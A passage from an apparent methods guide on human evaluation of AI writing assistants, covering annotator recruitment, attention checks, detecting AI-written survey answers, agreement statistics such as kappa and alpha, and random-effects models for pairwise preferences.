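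If the study had mixed general and trained readers in one panel, the prompted models would have won on writing quality only if trained readers made up less than about a quarter of it. Pooling the study's actual judgements, with 19 general readers for every three trained ones, gives the AI 53% and hides how strongly the trained readers disagreed. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, so the choice of readers affected only the size of its lead.

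The general readers also agreed with one another much less than the trained readers did about the quality of the prompted models' writing (a kappa of 0.08 versus 0.41). Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this because tastes vary. The general readers may also have read less carefully, since they earned about $15 an hour, while trained readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons. But the trained readers weren't neutral judges, since they came from the same programmes as the human writers and may have shared the writers' taste or recognised a chatbot's style.

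Chakrabarty and colleagues preregistered the study by publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting the data. The plan included the comparisons of human and AI writing within each group of readers, but not the statistical tests of whether the two groups differed. It also called for 120 general readers. The first version of the paper had 131 and reported an odds ratio of 1.55 for their quality judgments, and the revision had 516. Adding readers after seeing a result can raise the false-positive rate, but the confidence interval in the larger sample, 1.53 to 2.15, is well above 1. The researchers also replaced the planned mixed-effects model, which often failed to converge, with a simpler regression. They report that this didn't change the conclusions of the planned comparisons.

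For usefulness ratings, the writing-assistant team recruits people who write emails and reports at work and already use a writing assistant. It excludes employees who helped to build B. It does not require a degree, because a degree is a poor substitute for relevant experience. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, the inexperienced annotators who recognised AI text poorly had university degrees.

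### Training and pass marks

Training usually consists of practice items with feedback, followed by a test with a pass mark. Training can improve accuracy when each item has a true answer. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts and asked which one a person had written. Participants who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident. Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with three kinds of brief training, of which only training with examples had a significant effect.

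Feedback doesn't always help annotators improve. In *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020), workers on Mechanical Turk read a passage one sentence at a time and guessed where a machine had taken over from a human writer. They saw the right answer after each passage but improved little or not at all over ten passages. Ten may have been too few, and the workers had little reason to try, because they were paid for finishing whether or not they guessed correctly.

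The accuracy annotators for A and B can learn in this way, because the team can plant errors, such as a wrong meeting time, in practice drafts and point out any the annotators miss. A higher pass mark on the test rejects more weak annotators but also more good ones. Suppose the test has ten drafts. A pass mark of eight admits 99% of people who judge each draft correctly 95% of the time, but also 17% of those who are right only 60% of the time. Raising it to nine lowers these figures to 91% and 5%. A company that can easily replace the good annotators it rejects should choose nine.

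Usefulness has no such answer key. If the researchers prefer short emails and mark every choice of a longer one as wrong, annotators will learn to choose short emails, and people who like longer ones will fail the test. The remaining annotators will agree well, but the study will measure the researchers' taste. Such training makes sense only when the company wants annotators to apply a fixed standard, such as its own style guide. The team therefore trains its usefulness annotators only on points that the rubric settles, such as how to treat a refusal, and sets no pass mark for preferences.

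### Catching careless answers

Some annotators pass the test and then stop reading. Researchers use several checks to find them, and each has a weakness.

| Check | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention check | An item that tells the annotator which button to press | People can pass it and still skim the real items |
| Minimum time | Exclude anyone who spends under 30 seconds on a comparison | Someone can leave the page open without reading |
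| Known-answer item | A draft with a planted error | Works only where there is a right answer |
| Repeated item | The same pair later, with the sides swapped | Careful people also change their minds about close pairs |

Minimum time limits are often lenient. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the 30-second limit in the table, but reading two 450-word excerpts in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute. A team can set a more realistic limit by timing careful readers in the pilot.

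Known-answer items show whether annotators are doing the task. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, used them to evaluate German-to-English translations. In 5% of items they replaced the system's output with a correct reference translation, and in another 5% with the reference for a different sentence, which looks fine at a glance. They removed 5 of 88 annotators. In earlier trials, a few such people had done up to half of the work, and some had answered correctly at first and arbitrarily later. Checks should therefore continue throughout the session, and a cap on each person's share of the work, such as the 30 pairs in the A and B study, limits how much bad data one annotator can add.

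A few known-answer test questions aren't enough to judge an annotator. Khashabi and colleagues simulated careless annotators, who were right at most half the time, and good ones, who were right at least 95% of the time. When annotators had answered one to four test questions, the methods that rarely flagged good annotators caught at most a third of the careless ones. Looser methods caught about 85%, but 32% to 44% of the annotators they flagged were good. With 15 or more test questions, every method caught at least 87% of the careless annotators and almost never flagged a good one. These figures are optimistic because real annotators don't divide so neatly into two groups.

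Excluding people who fail an attention check doesn't necessarily improve the data. In the study by Dugan and colleagues, about a quarter of workers failed a check that required them to press a specified button. Removing them cut the data from 3,244 annotations to 1,848, but the share of paired annotations in which both people chose exactly the same sentence rose only from 18.3% to 18.6%. The annotators probably disagreed because the task was hard.

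The payment method also affects how carefully annotators work. Paying by the item rewards speed, and many of Dugan and colleagues' workers pasted the same explanation into several items. The writing-assistant team pays for the time a careful reader needed in the pilot.

### Careless answers and minority opinions

Many researchers look for careless annotators by checking who disagrees with the others. Suppose seven annotators like brief drafts and choose B, the briefer of two, 80% of the time, while three like detail and choose B 20% of the time. B's win rate is 62%, and two annotators chosen at random agree about 51% of the time. If the team removes the three for disagreeing, B's win rate rises to 80% and agreement to 68%. The study now looks more reliable, but nobody has read more carefully and it leaves out three in ten users. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, describes this as mistaking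 manufactured consensus for data quality.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on two datasets that still included the answers of known spammers. In the first, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experiences. The original researchers had used other checks to label 15% of participants in the first dataset and 19% in the second as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked participants with three common methods, including average agreement with everyone else, and removed those with the lowest scores.

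On the survey of workers, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harmful-language data, two of the three methods helped slightly when they removed the lowest 2–4% of people. Removing more made the remaining answers less varied and moved the average away from that of the genuine participants. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many filters are designed to detect random answers. A person who always clicks the most popular answer can even score well on agreement. Two datasets are limited evidence for a general rule, and the original spam labels may contain mistakes.

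A statistical model can sometimes separate the two kinds of disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses each annotator's group membership to look for disagreement that follows group lines. In simulations, it recovered the minority's answers even though the minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. But it needs enough people from each group to judge an item, and a study with ten annotators per question doesn't have them.

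The writing-assistant team therefore excludes people only for behaviour that doesn't depend on which version they prefer. One rule excludes any usefulness annotator who chooses the same side of the screen in 25 or more of their 30 pairs. B appears on the left in 15 of those pairs, so even someone who strongly prefers B should choose left about half the time. If there are no ties and the annotator has no preference for a side, choosing the same side that often would happen by chance in about one session in 3,000. The team writes this rule down before collecting any data and will report the results with and without the excluded annotators.

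### Annotators who use AI

Annotators can also use a language model to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so when they had to summarise a text. Workers have less to gain from using AI to choose between two drafts, because choosing takes less effort than writing a summary. Checking every sentence for errors, however, is tedious enough that they may be tempted to use it.

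Since then, AI agents have become able to complete whole surveys by themselves. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Researchers designed those checks to catch people who weren't reading the questions, so they rarely catch an agent that reads every one.

The number of AI agents taking part in real studies depends heavily on the platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve tests on several AI agents and on 211 people in person, and kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, that share ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on a service that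 recruits from Mechanical Turk. The samples were small, with 76 to 205 participants per platform, and a person who pasted in text could also fail.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study with a similar spread. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector.

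Tests for agents can miss people who get help with only some of their answers. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Trying to copy or paste doesn't prove that someone used AI, though many of the answers looked machine-written. The 45% here and the 6% above can both be right because they measure different things.

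AI-generated answers can change a study's conclusion. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in the Mechanical Turk sample and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed flagged responses, the difference was no longer significant.

The same could happen to A and B. Suppose people choose B 48% of the time, but the AI tools that some annotators secretly use choose it 65% of the time. If the tools supply 6% of the answers, B's win rate is 49%. If they supply 41%, it is

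$$0.59 \times 48\% + 0.41 \times 65\% = 55\%,$$

and the company replaces A with a version that its users like slightly less. As Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out, an agent can answer questions about a shampoo fluently without ever having used it. It can equally well choose between two emails that it will never have to send.

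The most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' study recorded how people type. It looked for unusually fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes and suspicious pasting. Other tests used invisible text that only a machine would read, or asked for something an AI can do and most people can't. The five tests together caught every agent whose designer didn't know about them, except when a person helped the agent. One designer who knew the tests built an agent that evaded them, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests so that nobody can prepare for them. A study that records only clicks has no typing to analyse, so the writing-assistant team would need to ask annotators for a short written reason for some choices.

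Researchers can also discourage AI use. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of a summarising task. Estimated AI use fell from 27.6% to about 16% when the instructions explicitly asked workers not to use AI and the page made copying harder. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had almost no effect. Blocking copying also removes one of the clues that reveal AI use. Of 31 workers who had left clear signs of using AI, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

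Some survey respondents who appear to be bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation that found people outside the target country, with little English, answering surveys for money. Some used accounts bought on Facebook. A short conversation in English would identify these respondents, though a test for AI may not.

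The writing-assistant team has only twenty annotators, so it can hold that conversation with each of them. It then runs the sessions over video with shared screens, so that the accuracy annotators can look up facts while a supervisor checks that they don't paste the drafts into a chatbot. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervision the most secure option, but it takes a lot of staff time. It also raises privacy concerns, so the team asks for consent and doesn't record the sessions.

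## Repeating judgements to measure noise

Even supervised annotators who read every word will disagree about some drafts, and the same person may choose B on Monday and A on Thursday. The team can measure disagreement between annotators by having a second person judge the same item, and measure each annotator's consistency by having them judge it again later.

### The same annotator or a different one

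Asking annotators to judge the same pairs again after a delay shows how consistent their judgements are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair was written with access to personal information about the person judging it. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply in 51 (68%). Everyone judged replies to their own questions, so differences in taste between people can't explain the changed answers.

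Participants who had called a reply "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". It makes sense that people reverse close choices more often, but with so few comparisons the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points.

The team should swap the sides for the second showing, or someone who always clicks "left" will look perfectly consistent.

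If a second annotator judges the same pair and gives a different answer, the cause can be inconsistency or a lasting difference between the two people. Repeating one annotator's judgements can't reveal such lasting differences. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated scores from three model judges, each using four wordings of the same instructions. When one model scored the same texts five times with one wording, the scores agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha about 0.93). But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 once differences between models and wordings counted as noise. A single human annotator who judges everything twice could look just as reliable, even if a colleague would have picked different winners.

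### What one judgement per item hides

If one person judges each pair and B wins 55% of them, the team can't tell whether the requests differ or the annotators are nearly guessing. Every annotator might pick B on the same 55% of requests and A on the other 45%, or every pair might be close to a toss-up, with any annotator having a 55% chance of picking B. Both situations would produce the same data.

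If an annotator prefers model A's output to model B's in 55% of pairs, every pair may be a near toss-up, or A may be clearly better on 55% of requests and B on the rest. Having a second annotator judge the same pairs can distinguish these cases. In the first case, the two annotators agree 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. In the second case, they always agree, and the evaluators can look for the kinds of request that A handles better.

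The team can find this out by repeating only some of the judgements, and its plan already gives 50 of the 250 pairs to two annotators. If the two agree on 75% of those pairs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. That is rough, but enough to distinguish annotators who are nearly guessing from annotators who nearly always agree. The team needs to choose the 50 pairs at random, because if it repeated only the pairs that looked close, it would underestimate agreement on the rest.

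### Measures of agreement

| Measure | Definition | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | $p_o$, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer | Any set of answers |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o - p_c)/(1 - p_c)$ | Two annotators choosing between categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | $1 - D_o/D_e$ | Any number of annotators, with gaps in the data |
| Intraclass correlation | Variance between items divided by total variance | Ratings on a scale |

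In kappa, $p_c$ is the agreement expected if two annotators assigned their answers to items at random, with each annotator giving each answer as often as they did in the study. In alpha, $D_o$ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between judgements picked at random from the whole study. For ratings, alpha can treat 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 and 5.

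Kappa and alpha can be very low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 drafts for serious errors:

| | Second annotator: no serious error | Second annotator: serious error |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: no serious error** | 90 | 5 |
| **First annotator: serious error** | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the drafts. But each of them passes 95% of drafts, so chance alone would produce 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement. Kappa is

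$$\frac{0.900 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = -0.05,$$

and alpha is also about −0.05. If the 90 agreements had been 45 drafts that both passed and 45 that both failed, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which two examiners decided from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because they both passed 52 dogs and both failed only one. When the researchers rearranged the data to make passes and failures about equally common, keeping the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

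A team can calculate agreement separately for each answer. For "serious error", it doubles the number of drafts that both annotators flagged and divides by the total number of flags from both annotators. In the invented table, agreement is 180/190 = 95% on "no serious error" and 0/10 = 0% on "serious error". The 0% is the relevant figure because the accuracy gate depends on serious errors.

Kappa is undefined when both annotators give the same single answer for every item. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators marked all 400 stated preferences in a set as still valid, which makes chance agreement 100% and the formula 0/0. Switching to a measure that gives higher values doesn't help much. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found that one such measure, the AC1 index, stays close to raw agreement when all the agreement is on one answer. AC1 would be high for the table of drafts, even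 though the annotators never flagged the same draft. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining the patterns of disagreement. For the dogs' left eyes, the 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

For ratings, the intraclass correlation depends on whether differences in strictness count as disagreement. Kishore's simulation also includes three human raters, whose scores had a variance of 0.871 between texts, 0.145 from the raters' strictness and 0.391 from everything else. If the actual scores matter, for instance because a text needs a 4 to pass, the correlation is

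$$\frac{0.871}{0.871 + 0.145 + 0.391} = 0.62.$$

If only the order of the texts matters and every rater scores every text, differences in strictness cancel out and the correlation is 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69. Statisticians call this version consistency, and the version that counts differences in strictness absolute agreement. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a consistency value well above the absolute agreement value shows that some raters are systematically stricter than others.

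### How often anything can match a single judgement

Teams often test a model judge by counting how often it matches a human judgement. When people disagree with one another, even a perfect judge can't match all of their judgements.

Suppose every pair of drafts has a majority answer that each annotator gives with probability $p$. Two annotators agree if both give the majority answer or both give the other one, so

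$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If they agree 75% of the time, $p$ is about 0.85. A judge that always gives the majority answer matches a single annotator 85% of the time, and no judge can do better on average.

*TripScore* (2025) used a version of this formula for three possible answers. Travel specialists compared two itineraries and either chose one or said that neither was good enough. Two specialists agreed 71.7% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 83.9%. As a check, the paper predicted that three specialists would all agree 59.4% of the time, and they did 59.0% of the time. This is weak support for the assumption that every item has the same $p$, because when three people rarely give three different answers, their pairwise agreement almost determines how often all three agree.

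The assumption matters because the ceiling is lower when items differ. If half the pairs have an obvious winner ($p = 1$) and half are toss-ups ($p = 0.5$), two annotators still agree 75% of the time. The best possible judge matches every judgement on the obvious pairs and half of those on the toss-ups, for a ceiling of 75%. An agreement rate of 75% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 75% to 85%.

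*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports a ceiling of 87.1%, above this range, for one of the political-science datasets it reuses. People judged which of two survey answers showed more knowledge, and 140 pairs received more than one judgement. Two judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, so the formula gives a ceiling of at most 85.5%. Differences in $p$ between pairs can't explain the higher figure, because they would lower the ceiling.

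The reported ceiling of 87.1% is probably so high because each judgement was counted in the majority it was compared with. The dataset has 357 judgements, about 2.6 per pair. When only two people judge a pair and they disagree, either answer matches one of them. With two or three judgements per pair, the share that match their own majority is (1 + agreement)/2, or 87.6% here, which is close to the reported figure. The same method would give a ceiling of 75% if people judged by flipping coins, although nothing can predict a coin flip correctly more than half the time. The 87.1% is a correct limit for the judgements already in the dataset, but it is too high for new ones.

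The same problem affects *TASTE* (2026), in which five designers compared each pair of graphic designs. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. The paper gives a ceiling of 74.1% and describes it as one rater's agreement with the majority of the other four. But those splits produce 74.1% only if each rater's own vote counts towards the majority:

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 = 0.741.$$

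The splits imply that two raters agree 57.6% of the time, so the ceiling for matching a new rater is about 70% or lower. They also provide little evidence that some pairs were harder than others. If $p$ were 0.695 for every pair, chance alone would produce unanimous votes on 16% of pairs, 4–1 splits on 39% and 3–2 splits on 45%.

With few annotators per item, the ceiling also depends heavily on how it is estimated. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) analysed texts with an average of 3.4 emotion labels each. For a choice between seven categories, estimates of the highest possible accuracy ranged from 61% to 74%, depending on the method. Inoshita estimates the ceiling from some annotators and scores models against others, to avoid using the same judgements for both.

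A judge can match a majority or an average more often than one person. If $p$ is 0.85 for every item, a perfect judge matches the majority of five new annotators about 97% of the time. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) similarly argues that agreement between two human essay raters understates how well a model could match their average, especially when the raters are noisy. A model judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another without being better than a person.

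### Averaging several judgements

Let $r$ be the reliability of one judgement, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items. Averaging $k$ independent judgements leaves those differences intact and divides the variance of the noise by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

| Reliability of one judgement | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Judgements needed for 0.90 |
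|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 66 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 21 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 6 |

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found reliabilities in the lower part of this range. Crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities. Each conversation received about five sets of ratings.

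The researchers estimated reliability with two statistical models. Their one-way model divides the variance into differences between conversations and noise, so a worker's strictness counts as noise. Their crossed model has a separate term for strictness. Three of the 18 qualities show the range of results:

| Quality | Crossed, one rating | Crossed, average of about five | One-way, one rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
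|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The one-way estimate was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. These zeros more likely come from a problem in fitting the one-way model than from differences in strictness, the explanation Müller and colleagues give. Their crossed formula also divides by the total variance, including strictness, and workers received conversations at random, so the two estimates should nearly agree, as they do for transparency. Alpha also treats differences in strictness as disagreement, and it is close to the crossed estimate. Therefore, 0.30 is the better estimate for one accuracy rating.

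The number of judgements needed per item can vary a good deal within one study. *SCRIBE* (2026) had people rate 323 items with and without context, and estimated that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with it. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rating had a reliability of about 0.39 without context and about 0.25 with it.

These figures measure how well an average separates one item from another. A comparison of A and B averages over hundreds of items, so it can be stable even when the annotators agree poorly on each item. But averaging can't remove an error that all the annotators share. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated model judges, and none of the reliability or agreement measures revealed it.

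### Error or taste

Disagreement can mean that an annotator made a mistake. If the user asked for a meeting at 3 and the draft says 2, an annotator who finds no error is wrong. In such cases it makes sense to treat the disagreement as noise, and more judgements will usually bring the team closer to the right answer.

Two people can disagree about how useful an output is without either being wrong. If one wants a brief email and the other a warm one, the average of their ratings reflects neither person's judgement. Inoshita cites a large body of research that treats disagreement on subjective questions as information, but also warns that the disagreement in a dataset mixes real ambiguity with annotators' mistakes. Treating all of it as ambiguity makes the texts look more ambiguous than they are.

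Agreement between annotators can't show which reading is right. In the earlier example, seven of ten annotators choose B, the briefer draft, 80% of the time, and the other three choose it 20% of the time. Suppose a second group of ten has no lasting differences in taste, and each member chooses B 62% of the time. Suppose also that, in both groups, each annotator's chance of choosing B is the same on every pair and occasion.

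| | Seven prefer brief drafts, three prefer detail | No lasting differences in taste |
|---|---|---|
| B's win rate | 62% | 62% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 51% | 53% |
| Agreement with one's own earlier choice | 68% | 53% |

The groups have identical win rates and almost the same agreement between annotators. Only asking the same people again shows that the first group has stable preferences. Separating differences in taste from inconsistency therefore requires the same annotators to judge the same items at least twice.

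Psychologists have used this design to study taste. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* had people rate artworks and faces in two sessions. Its statistical model included a term for each combination of judge and item, which captures a person's lasting liking for a particular picture. With only one session, the model could not have separated that liking from random noise.

The share of disagreement that comes from personal taste depends on the question. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, so personal taste can explain little of the disagreement. Ratings of how dominant the faces looked correlated at 0.62 with people's own earlier ratings and at 0.37 with other people's.

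Both readings can be true of the same data. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, people's two ratings of the same voice correlated at only 0.49 on average, so much of the variation was inconsistency. Personal taste accounted for between 59% and 75% of the stable variation, depending on the kind of singing or speech. I expect less personal taste in judgements of work emails, because the request and the rubric limit what counts as useful, but these studies can't confirm that.

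Stable disagreement can come from a misunderstanding rather than taste, since an annotator who misreads the instructions the same way both times will look consistent. Written reasons can help the team tell the two apart. For accuracy judgements, the team can also use drafts with planted errors to check whether annotators notice them.

The team doesn't need to separate taste from inconsistency to decide whether to replace A with B, because the win rate averages over users either way. The distinction would matter if the company could offer both versions. If three in ten users reliably prefer A, they would benefit from the choice, but if people are mostly inconsistent, few would. To get an early indication of how consistent people are, the team asks the three people who test the rubric in the pilot to judge the same pairs again a few days later, before they discuss their disagreements. Three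 people can't represent the users, but if they reverse a third of their own choices, the team should look for ambiguity in the usefulness question before it collects the 600 judgements.

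## Treating annotators as a random effect

Suppose the team had three annotators instead of twenty judge the same 200 pairs of drafts for usefulness, and B won 330 of the 600 comparisons, or 55%. A test that treats the 600 judgements as independent gives a p-value of 0.014, meaning that two equally good systems would produce a result at least this lopsided only 1.4% of the time. The team would probably announce that B is better, but three other annotators might have preferred A. If one of the original three likes brief drafts and B writes briefly, that taste affects all 200 of that person's judgements.

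A *random effect* is a term in a statistical model that treats the annotators as a sample from a larger population. The margin of error then allows for the chance that the study happened to recruit people who favour B.

### A model of the 600 judgements

Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if annotator $j$ prefers B on item $i$, and 0 if they prefer A. A simple model is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \text{item}_i + \text{annotator}_j + e_{ij}.$$

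Here $\mu$ is the target quantity, B's win rate across all the requests and annotators the team wants to generalise to. The item term is how much better or worse than usual B does on one request. The annotator term is an annotator's personal lean towards one system. It excludes general harshness, which cancels out in a comparison. The residual $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, including an annotator's taste for a particular draft and inconsistency.

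In an invented example where two systems are equally good overall, the variances are 0.05 for items, 0.01 for annotators and 0.19 for the residual. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a single choice between the systems. An annotator variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.10, so about two thirds of annotators would choose B on 40% to 60% of pairs. Two annotators would agree on 60% of pairs, which is low but not unusual.

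When the same $J$ people judge all $I$ items, the variance of the overall win rate is

$$\frac{0.05}{I} + \frac{0.01}{J} + \frac{0.19}{IJ} = \frac{0.05}{200} + \frac{0.01}{3} + \frac{0.19}{600} = 0.0039.$$

The standard error is the square root, 0.062. The naive calculation, which treats the judgements as independent, gives $\sqrt{0.25/600} = 0.020$. Annotators have the smallest of the three variances, but they contribute 85% of the uncertainty because their variance is divided by only three.

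A naive 5% test finds a significant difference whenever B's win rate is more than 1.96 × 0.020 = 0.040 away from 50%. That threshold is only 0.64 of the real standard error, so if A and B were equally good, the test would still give a false positive 52% of the time. The observed lead of five points is 0.8 real standard errors, which is negligible evidence of a difference.

Thirty annotators could share the same work, with each making 20 judgements and three judging each item. This would reduce the annotator term to 0.01/30, the standard error to 0.030 and the false-positive rate to about 18%.

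| Design | Naive standard error | Actual standard error | False-positive rate of a naive 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 annotators, 200 items, 600 judgements | 0.020 | 0.062 | 52% |
| 30 annotators, 200 items, 600 judgements | 0.020 | 0.030 | 18% |
| 3 annotators, 2,000 items, 6,000 judgements | 0.006 | 0.058 | 83% |
| The team's plan: 10 annotators, 250 items, 300 judgements | 0.029 | 0.043 | 19% |

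Adding items makes the naive test worse, because the naive standard error shrinks while the three annotators' leanings stay the same. In simulations of model judges, Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that naive confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

The team's own plan is uneven, since two people judge some pairs and one person judges the rest. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a formula that covers such designs:

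$$\frac{\nu_{\text{item}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \nu_{\text{ann}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{ann}} + \sigma^2_e}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of judgements and each $\nu$ is the average number of judgements, counting itself, that share a judgement's item or annotator. In the team's plan $\nu_{\text{ann}}$ is 30 and $\nu_{\text{item}}$ is 1.33, which gives a standard error of 0.043. A 56% win rate would then have a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 6 in the naive calculation.

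The team can estimate the annotator variance from its own results. Suppose the ten annotators' personal win rates for B have a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points, a variance of 0.018. With 30 judgements each, their win rates would have a variance of about 0.24/30 = 0.008 even if nobody leaned either way. The leans account for the remaining 0.010. Software for mixed-effects models, which combine random effects with fixed quantities such as $\mu$, estimates all the variances together.

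### Logistic and ordinal versions

The model above is easy to calculate with, but it can predict win rates below 0% or above 100%. A logistic model avoids this by working with log-odds. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ prefers B on item $i$,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \text{item}_i + \text{annotator}_j.$$

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used this mixed model for blind comparisons of short stories. Seven students of English or psychology judged 60 pairs, 20 for each of three match-ups between language models. In one match-up, GPT-5's stories won 60% of the 140 votes against GPT-4o's. If the votes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 68%. The mixed model gave an interval of 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%, so the result doesn't establish which language model's stories readers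 in general would prefer.

The annotator variance in that match-up was 0.49 on the log-odds scale, which means about two thirds of readers would each choose GPT-5 in between 43% and 75% of pairs. Across all match-ups and qualities, the median annotator variance was 0.38, equivalent to about 0.02 in the simple model. The invented value of 0.01 is therefore not exaggerated, although people probably differ more about stories than about work emails.

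The logistic intercept $\beta_0$ describes an average annotator on an average item, which is not quite the average win rate. If $\beta_0$ is 0.5 and the two variances add up to 2, the average annotator picks B on an average item 62% of the time, but B wins about 60% of all comparisons. The company wants to estimate the 60%, so the analyst should average the predicted probabilities over items and annotators.

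With a tie option, the three possible answers have an order: A wins, tie, B wins. An ordinal model uses two thresholds to separate them:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{A wins}) = -t - \eta_{ij}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} P(\text{A wins or tie}) = t - \eta_{ij},$$

where logit means log-odds, $\eta_{ij} = \beta + \text{item}_i + \text{annotator}_j$ is B's advantage, and $t$ controls how common ties are. With $t = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$, A wins 27% of the time, B wins 50%, and they tie 23% of the time. Ratings from 1 to 5 work the same way with four thresholds. This version suits the team's usefulness question, once the analyst merges "both usable" and "neither usable" into a single tie.

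### Random intercepts and random slopes

A *random intercept* is a separate starting point for each annotator. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, gives the example of one annotator who is very sensitive to hateful posts and another who is not. A *random slope* lets an effect, such as the gap between B's ratings and A's, differ between annotators.

When annotators rate each draft separately, the model needs both a random intercept and a random slope for each annotator. The intercept accounts for how harshly the annotator rates overall, and the slope accounts for how much they favour one system. Subtracting A's rating from B's removes the intercept and leaves the slope, so the random slope in a model of ratings does the same job as the random intercept in a model of pairwise choices. An analyst who fits only random intercepts to ratings has therefore not allowed for annotators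 who favour B.

Guo and colleagues, who compared a chatbot with diabetes clinicians, fitted random intercepts for case and rater but no random slope for the source of the answer. Their 95% interval for the chatbot's lead, 0.69 to 0.87 points, therefore doesn't allow for differences in how much each of the six raters favoured the chatbot. If that preference had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across raters, the standard error would rise from about 0.05 to 0.13. The lead of 0.78 would still be well above zero, but the interval would be nearly three times as wide.

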